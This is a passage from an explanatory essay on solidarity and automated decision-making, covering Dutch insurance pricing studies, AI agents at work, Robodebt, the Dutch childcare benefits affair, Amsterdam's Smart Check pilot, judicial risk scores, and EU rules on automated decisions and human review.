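The best recent evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the insurers' association has tracked the spread of premiums since 2017. The 2025 edition of *Solidariteitsmonitor* (Hoen and Schaffers, 2025) uses almost 3.9 million premiums that insurers would charge 93,657 invented customers for car liability, home contents, buildings, personal liability and term life insurance. Its index is the average coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the premiums divided by their mean. In the example above, the index would be 0 with a single premium and 1.5 with individual pricing.

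The Dutch index rose from 0.69 in 2017 to 0.85 in 2022, then fell to 0.73 by 2025. Most of the rise and fall came from term life insurance, where the sample of insurers changed as new companies entered the market. Hoen and Schaffers therefore separated differences between one insurer's customers, which could indicate less solidarity, from differences between insurers, which mostly reflect competition. For non-life insurance, differences between customers of the same insurer had grown slightly, while those between insurers had shrunk. Insurance had also become more affordable, and insurers rejected fewer applicants than in 2017. The association concludes that data use does not seem to have caused problems so far.

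An industry body has an interest in that conclusion, but it designed the measure to detect problems by deliberately choosing many extreme cases, such as old people, young people and residents of bad neighbourhoods. However, the index cannot show why premiums diverge, and the small rise within non-life insurers is the kind of change one would expect if prediction were slowly reducing the subsidy.

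Insurers can also use data to predict things other than risk. AFM's *Een eerlijke premie voor loyale verzekerden* (2025) examines whether loyal customers pay more, using 47.7 million policies counted over three years. For each policy, AFM divided the premium by what the insurer expected the policy to cost. Suppose two customers each have an expected cost of 500. If the newer customer pays 550 and the other, who has stayed for nine years, pays 605, their ratios are 1.10 and 1.21. The loyal customer's ratio is 10 per cent higher although the risk is the same.

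In 2023, nearly half of the insurers had, for at least one product, a ratio at least 5 per cent higher for customers of nine years or more than for those in their second year. Other insurers charged loyal customers lower margins, so the market average hardly differed between the two groups. People who seldom switch tend to be older, have less education and earn less. AFM also cites the British regulator's finding that insurers there had built sophisticated models to predict which customers would leave.

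Actuarial fairness does not justify this practice, since loyal customers are no riskier than new ones. The practice is closer to the reverse of solidarity, because customers who stay pay for the discounts of those who shop around. But it does not require advanced AI or elaborate planning. AFM's *Uitkomsten gesprekken margepersonalisatie* (2025) reports that when AFM asked the Dutch insurers to explain the higher margins, the insurers called them undesirable and mentioned causes such as welcome discounts that had run on too long.

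Regulators in several European countries have banned pricing by loyalty. The EU's Test-Achats ruling removed gender as a pricing factor, as the insurance software company KASKO notes, while people still argue about credit scores and health data. Such a ban deliberately restores a subsidy. If only gender distinguished the 90 from the ten, everyone would again pay 1,000. But an insurer that knew people's jobs and shopping habits might reconstruct much of the difference without recording anyone's gender. Postcodes can have a similar effect. Huang and Xin's *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* describes two equally experienced, safe drivers who live across the street from each other. One pays hundreds of dollars more because the street divides two ZIP codes.

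The newest AI has so far played a modest part in this. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers used generative AI, mostly still in trials. In *Keynote speech for AAE's European conference of actuaries*, EIOPA's chair, Hielkema (2026), said that AI may affect prices and access to insurance, but also that insurers have priced risks with statistical models for decades. Those models are easier to explain than a large neural network but can still produce unfair results. A formula with a dozen terms would be enough to separate the ten people from the 90.

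### Working without colleagues

Software can weaken solidarity at work by replacing the colleagues a worker might have stood with. In *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Juri Viehoff imagines an engineer whose colleagues retire or move to other departments one by one and are replaced by AI agents. The engineer keeps the same tasks, salary and job security, but Viehoff thinks the engineer has still lost solidarity.

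Part of the loss concerns what Viehoff calls productive solidarity, which arises when people make something together that they all value, as in a newsroom or a surgical team. Each person sees that the others' work is essential, and the others acknowledge theirs. The rest concerns labour solidarity, the bond between people who live by selling their work and have a common interest in resisting exploitation. It depends on workers having places to meet and find out that they have the same complaint, which AI agents cannot share, and those agents belong to the employer.

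Strikes could lose much of their force when people work with AI agents instead of colleagues. A team of ten people can stop the work by walking out, but an engineer who works with nine agents has nobody on the team to organise a strike with, and nine-tenths of the work may continue if the engineer walks out alone.

Viehoff also claims that an AI system cannot respond to a worker's initiative. This is no longer true in the ordinary sense, because an agent can take up an engineer's idea, improve it and praise it. In *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, Bieber and Unruh (2025) accept that artificial colleagues can give useful advice and encouragement, and that people can achieve things with them. But they argue that such an agent has nothing of its own to sacrifice, and that its compliments are worth less as recognition because a task that exhausts a person may be trivial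 for a machine.

They doubt that even an AI with feelings and goals of its own could fully replace human colleagues, since its needs and experiences would probably be so unlike ours. That seems less convincing, because people have often made sacrifices for others whose lives were very different from theirs, and a machine that did the same would arguably be showing solidarity.

Their more practical argument is about people who still work together. Colleagues learn to compromise and to deal with people they would not have chosen as friends, and Bieber and Unruh think this also benefits democracy. A trainee who puts every question to an agent may never have a reason to ask a colleague. Bieber and Unruh propose that policy give strict priority to relationships between human colleagues. Taken literally, that could be harmful, for example if a hospital had to reject a system that catches dangerous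 errors because nurses would consult one another less.

A Dutch version of Viehoff's argument, published the same month, suggests milder remedies: placing AI agents in teams that still include people, giving workers a say in which technology their employer adopts, and strengthening unions and similar institutions. The first would help the engineer directly. The other two depend on workers still being able to act together, so they may come too late for a firm that has already replaced most of its staff.

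### When software is the manager

Far more people are already managed by software than work with an AI colleague. In algorithmic management, software does tasks that supervisors used to do, such as allocating shifts, giving instructions and measuring performance. For *Algorithmic management*, Håkansta, Lind and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 workers and five full-time union employees in Swedish warehouses, shops and transport firms. They concluded that these systems tend to individualise workers and may isolate them, which goes against solidarity between union members.

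The results differed a lot between industries. Warehouse workers described unsustainable workloads, a union branch with little power, and conflicts with both management and one another. Many transport workers had resigned themselves to the software, largely because it belonged to a client further up the subcontracting chain and their own employer could not change it. Shop workers often found the systems helpful, and when they didn't, union or safety representatives took up the problem. People on insecure contracts kept quiet for fear of losing extra shifts.

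The study cannot show that software caused the conflicts in the warehouses, because it did not compare them with warehouses run by human supervisors. Fifteen of the 16 workers were also union representatives, who probably notice threats to the union more than others do. But the contrast between shops and transport suggests that the effect depends a good deal on whether workers can complain to somebody who can change the system.

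Some employers have used data more directly against union organising. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a campaign document from a privacy group, says that Whole Foods tracked possible union activity with measures including employee loyalty and racial identity, and that consultants compiled files on hospital workers to score their "union risk". *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that surveillance was a recurring tactic in disputes at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University.

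A union-risk score predicts solidarity. An accurate score identifies the people who are likely to stand up for their colleagues, so the better a system represents solidarity, the more useful it is to an employer who wants to prevent it. The consultants' files are a real parallel to the hypothetical landlord's use of a distress score to find tenants he can pressure.

According to Michigan State University's *Hye Jin Rho research reveals how union leaders navigate power relations* (2026), leaders of hotel housekeepers' unions help members work out together what the software is doing and train them to deal with it. They also negotiate with management and adapt their protests to the new conditions. Equitable Growth (2026) describes how American unions have long bargained for limits on invasive technology and for advance notice of it.

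Couriers who work alone under an app's instructions still form groups to support one another, and *Resistance, accommodation, or assimilation* (2025) questions whether researchers should always see this as resistance. When couriers warn each other about a locked gate, they help one another but also speed up the platform's deliveries. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 platform managers to find out whether workers' resistance ends up strengthening the systems they oppose. It could do so if, for example, couriers agree to decline every order below a certain fee, because the platform then gets a precise record of the lowest fee they will accept. The platform could then pay exactly that, or offer a little more to the few couriers who seem most likely to abandon the agreement.

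### Solidarity as a principle of AI policy

In 2019, solidarity appeared in more than a third of the world's constitutions but in almost no ethical guidelines for AI. A proposal from that year would have made it a principle with two parts. Societies would redistribute the productivity gains from AI and make sure its burdens did not increase inequality. They would also assess a system's long-term effects before using it, so that it did not make any group of people irrelevant.

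Guidelines that do mention solidarity often explain it in terms of fairness or human dignity, so it is hard to see what the word adds. The insurance example suggests that it directs attention to people such as the ten who pay 4,500 more under individual pricing. The total stays at 100,000, so someone who only added up costs and benefits would find no difference between the two systems.

It would not settle who has to help them. That could be the 90 other customers, all taxpayers, or the shareholders of the company that sold the smartwatches. Designing a system for solidarity, unlike designing one for privacy, requires asking who belongs to the community, and engineers have no authority to decide that for everyone else. They can consult the people a system will affect, but they may not know who those people are if a buyer later uses the system for something else. Legislatures and unions are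 better placed to decide, because their members can argue about what they owe one another and then bind themselves to it.

Sharing the gains from AI is also different from a machine showing solidarity. Suppose a government taxes the companies that run AI agents and pays every resident 500 a year. As with the benefits office, any solidarity is among the citizens who voted for the tax. Conversely, a machine that really cared about its users could belong to a company that kept all the profits.

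A share of the money also doesn't replace what people lose when they no longer need one another. The engineer could receive the 500 and a generous pay rise and still eat lunch alone. If the company then cut everyone's pension, the engineer would have to learn from the news whether anyone else was angry.

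## Automated decisions on benefits and sentences, and the right to a human decision

A benefits claimant has only one government to apply to, whereas someone who dislikes how an insurer treats them can look for another. A public authority's software can also repeat a mistake hundreds of thousands of times before anyone stops it. Bad statistics or bad policy could do the same damage as the lack of compassion that critics often blame, but would need different remedies. Official inquiries and journalists have examined three systems in enough detail to allow a comparison of these explanations.

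### Robodebt and the averaged income

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed benefit overpayments. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it relied heavily on income averaging. This was a fixed rule, not a learned model. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated each share as the person's actual income for that fortnight.

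A simplified example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, recipients can earn 100 dollars before it shrinks, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other half:

| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
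| Benefit due each fortnight | 500 | 50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 650 |

She received 6,500 dollars and was entitled to all of it, but the averaged figures give her a debt of 5,850 dollars.

The rule would have been right for someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. But many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, as an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission points out in The Conversation. Students are especially likely to be misjudged because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. In the example, someone who earns nothing one fortnight and 200 dollars the next is due 950 dollars, but averaging gives 1,000. Because the scheme was designed to find debts, recipients mostly noticed the errors that went against them.

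The Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The government collected more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them, as The New Daily (2023) reports. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement the following year.

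The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The preface to its report describes averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious doubts about the scheme's legality. The report also discusses the part played by social stigma (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

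Bad statistics produced the false debts, but anyone who had worked through a case like the one above could have found the mistake. It lasted more than four years because the government wanted the savings and its policy left recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips from years earlier. More empathy might have helped officials take the complaints seriously. But sympathy alone would not have helped the woman in the example, who needed someone to apply the law correctly because she did not owe the 5,850 dollars.

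### Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A learned model played a part in this case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a self-learning "risk classification model" that used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model's score was meant to show how likely an application was to be inaccurate, which is not the same as fraudulent.

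Civil servants then checked the applications with high scores. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3 per cent of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below 20,000 euros. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks and other supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

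The score did not cause all of this difference. BTW Media notes that the tax authority used nationality in several separate processes, and that the regulator's findings do not show that nationality decided every file. In May 2018, the tax authority's records still listed a second nationality for more than 1.4 million people, four years after it should have deleted the information. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the Dutch data protection authority called this use of nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper".

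A model can also make officials' existing suspicions look like evidence. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and in each group one application in ten contains an error. Officials suspect the first group more, so they check 400 of its families and 200 from the second, and find 40 and 20 errors. If someone trains a model on these records and counts every unchecked application as correct, the first group appears to make errors twice as often. Officials who follow the model will then go back to the families they already suspected. Training only on the checked applications would avoid the problem in this example, because the error rate among them is 10 per cent for both groups.

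But a high score only led to a check. What happened afterwards ruined families. Parents had to document their childcare costs and show that they had paid their own share. For years the tax authority treated this as all or nothing, so a parent who had received 10,000 euros and could not account for a few hundred might have to repay all of it. Officials also labelled some parents' conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Parents who went to court often lost there too. *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (Dutch News, 2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority condemned the rulings against parents by the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

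If the tax authority had picked families by lottery under the same rules, the discrimination in selection would have disappeared, but the families picked would still have faced ruin over a missing receipt. If it had kept the score but made the rules proportionate, it would still have checked parents of foreign descent more than others, which is unjust, but a small mistake would have led to a small bill. The biased score thus helped determine who suffered, while the law and officials determined how much. BTW Media, summarizing two parliamentary inquiries, also places most of the blame on institutions, including the legislature and the courts.

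Empathy could have made more difference here than in Australia, because people handled these files and some of them had room to act differently. In 2017, for example, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare affair when it developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) follows the project from the inside. The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It left out nationality and other obviously sensitive information, and chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. It also hired outside experts and consulted a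 council of benefit recipients and their advocates.

The model did not use nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers then changed how much weight different cases had in training, and the differences became much smaller. The city went on to pilot the model on real applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked its assessments.

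The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The city dropped the model later that year.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the model had learned from people officials had already chosen to investigate, who may differ from applicants in general. A fairness correction based on one population can fail in another. Some of the difference between groups could also have been chance, since there were only 1,600 applications and the model flagged only a fraction of them. Either way, the city had no good reason to continue, because the model didn't outperform the caseworkers and its benefits were too small to justify the risk.

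Smart Check therefore failed mainly for statistical reasons, which better policy did not fix. It did little harm because the city tested it on a small scale and published the result, which stopped the inaccurate model from spreading. Caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and their choices can be biased too.

Some objections would have applied even to a perfectly accurate model. The council of benefit recipients opposed the project, and many of its members saw it as another sign that the city distrusted them. A system built to find reasons for suspicion treats applicants as possible cheats, whoever operates it. The city could have used much the same data to find people who were entitled to help but had not applied. That would have been closer to solidarity, and a wrongly flagged person would only have received an unnecessary letter.

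### Equity and mercy

Aristotle gave the classic argument against deciding everything by rule in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but for some matters no general statement is right in every case. When a case arises that the lawmaker did not foresee, Aristotle wanted the judge to decide as the lawmaker would have done if present. He called this equity, which corrects a law's wording to achieve the justice the law was meant to achieve. He compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

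Mercy goes further, since a judge who shows it imposes less punishment than a correct application of the law would allow, perhaps because the offender is very young or has already suffered a great deal. In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum connects mercy to equity, arguing that a judge who follows the whole story of how a person came to do wrong will often see obstacles the person faced that make a gentler response appropriate.

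The Dutch parents needed equity, because no sensible lawmaker who had foreseen a family losing 10,000 euros over a few hundred would have wanted that result. The woman in the Robodebt example didn't need it, since averaging already conflicted with the law. The argument for equity is therefore an argument against harsh general rules, and software makes those rules worse only if it removes the last person who could have made an exception.

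A formula with 15 inputs cannot take account of a fact that is not among them. This objection is weaker against language models, which can take account of a parent's letter explaining that the missing receipts burned in a house fire. A language model might even produce a good explanation of why the lawmaker would have made an exception. But as Khan and colleagues found, a model's answer can change with the format of the question, and a parent's exception should not depend on formatting. Somebody must also have the authority to grant the exception and be accountable for it, and a model that only recommends exceptions does not meet either requirement.

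Equity does not obviously require feeling. The judge needs cognitive empathy and good judgement to understand the parent's situation and the purpose of the law. Mercy seems closer to empathic concern, although a judge could also grant it on principle, for example by giving every first offender a lighter sentence. A program could apply that principle too, but it would again be a general rule, and a case would eventually arise in which a first offender should not get the lighter sentence.

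### Inconsistent judges and biased scores

Defenders of automation reply that officials with discretion treat similar people differently. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared American immigration judges and found that Colombians in the same Miami court had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and 88 per cent with another. Differences between the judges' cases are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

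A more famous study probably exaggerates the problem. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 decisions by Israeli parole judges. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of cases at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break. Favourable decisions also took longer, and judges may avoid starting a long case shortly before lunch. Hunger could still have had some effect, but the size of the drop is poor evidence for it.

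The best case for risk scores comes from bail, where American judges decide whether to hold defendants before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on cases from New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in the order of its predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They counted failing to appear in court as crime. In their simulations, this rule could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The estimates assume that courts would follow the rule.

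Scores can be unfair to groups in ways that more accuracy would not necessarily fix. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score used in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the score had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white ones. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right. Suppose a score finds 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups, and that 60 per cent of those it flags in each group do reoffend:

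| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in the other group. Researchers have proved that no imperfect score can equalise all these measures when the groups reoffend at different rates, and the same limit applies to a judge's hunches. The recorded reoffending rates are also doubtful, because they usually count arrests, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally.

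*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, found that high risk scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, treating youth as a reason for mercy even though it raised the risk score.

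This leniency counts as a mistake if only reoffending is measured, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. Their finding also shows that discretion can follow a principle most people would recognise, so it need not be as arbitrary as it appears from the Miami figures. A legislature that agrees with the judges could tell developers to leave age out of the score, or even to count youth in the defendant's favour. The score would then predict reoffending less well, because the principle reduces accuracy whether judges or developers apply it.

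### Whether people feel heard

People care how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. Being heard therefore had some value apart from any influence on the decision.

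Whether people feel unheard when an algorithm makes a decision can depend on the type of decision. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave people descriptions of managerial decisions and said that either a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants found the two about equally fair for scheduling and assigning work. For hiring and evaluating staff, which they thought required human skills, they found the algorithm less fair and had more negative feelings about its decisions.

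In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, participants thought that proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap was smaller when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. It seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that the parties had not been able to speak. If so, courts could close part of the gap by showing that the system is accurate and that it considered what people told it.

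Participants in such experiments usually imagine somebody else's case, or one in which they have nothing at stake. People who live on benefits seem harder to persuade. In a study described by the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of it. Their attitude is sensible, since they would still have to pay rent while waiting for an appeal. It resembles the general preference for a human reader in experiments on empathy, but benefit recipients have a more practical reason for it because they would suffer the consequences of an error.

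People can also feel heard when what they say has no effect. A benefits office could add a chatbot that invites claimants to explain their situation, thanks them warmly and passes nothing on to the program that sets the amount. The result for the students who spoke too late to matter suggests that claimants might still feel heard. An office that wanted to treat people fairly would therefore have to check whether what claimants write ever changes decisions, as well as ask whether they are satisfied.

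### Article 22 and the courts

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection from decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have a legal effect on them or affect them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, and the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of an effect of similar importance. Data protection authorities read the article as a ban, so it protects people even if they do not object.

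An organisation can automate a decision despite the ban if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. With a contract or consent, people can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. If a law authorises the automation, it must include suitable safeguards. This last exception matters most for benefits, because parliaments in the EU can limit the right to a human decision by passing a law that lets software decide claims.

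Organisations can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but under the authorities' guidelines a token review is not enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A risk score like the Dutch one might therefore fall under Article 22 even if an official signs the final letter. It is less clear whether being chosen for a check affects a family enough to count. The same doubt applies to the score that determines how soon the tenant's benefits office opens a file, although a tenant can lose the flat after a delay of several weeks.

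In a second ruling, in February 2025, the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. A company cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to submit that claim to a court or regulator.

The largest case so far involved four Uber drivers, who challenged the company after its software flagged them for fraud and it closed their accounts (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). An Amsterdam appeal court found that, for three of them, Uber had not shown any meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

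In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers and not telling them enough about it. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained, and the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The authority's deputy chair, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

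Enforcement in public administration looks weaker. The same authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that Dutch agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" since the childcare affair, according to *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (Dutch News, 2024).

### Proposed changes, and the ban on reading emotions

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, if a human could make a decision just as well, that can count as evidence that automating it was not necessary for a contract. Turki explains that under the proposal, the existence of a human alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. Uber could then argue more easily that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with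 drivers.

The proposal could also let employers refuse a worker's request for data if the worker wanted it as evidence in a dispute. Six other Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company's software matched and priced their rides. A person who cannot learn how a decision was made will struggle to show that no human took part, so this change might weaken Article 22 more than any new wording in the article itself.

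Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection bodies want the law to keep a ban in principle on automated decisions. None of the proposed changes was in force by late 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Britain has already gone further and, since 5 February 2026, has allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except when they use sensitive data such as health information.

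The EU's AI Act deals more directly with cognitive empathy in machines. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, which leaves workers and students especially vulnerable. The law thus treats a machine's ability to recognise feelings as a danger when the machine belongs to someone with power over the person it observes.

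The ban has large gaps. It covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. Inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban, as CMS notes in its summary of the Commission's guidelines. An employer could not use a camera to look for anger in a meeting, but the ban would not stop it from using a language model to look for anger in staff emails, although data protection law might. The ban also allows call centres to monitor their customers' voices, and it does not extend to benefits offices.

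An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the Act's main requirements for many other systems. The rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides who gets public benefits and tools that help judges apply the law, now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

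### Do human reviewers change the result?

Both laws rely on human reviewers, but the evidence that reviewers help is mixed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them. He also warned that a nominal reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate.

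From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Some lacked the time, and others feared questions from their supervisors. The low rate of changes is unlikely to mean that the software was nearly always right, because it sorted people by a short questionnaire.

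Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a model gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

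This fits the standard of the Amsterdam court, which asked whether reviewers had the information and authority to reach a different result. An officer who saw only the tenant's income, savings and household size would have almost no grounds for changing the tenant's place in the queue. If the officer could also read the eviction notice and move the tenant to the front, the review might take ten minutes longer and allow the tenant to keep the flat.
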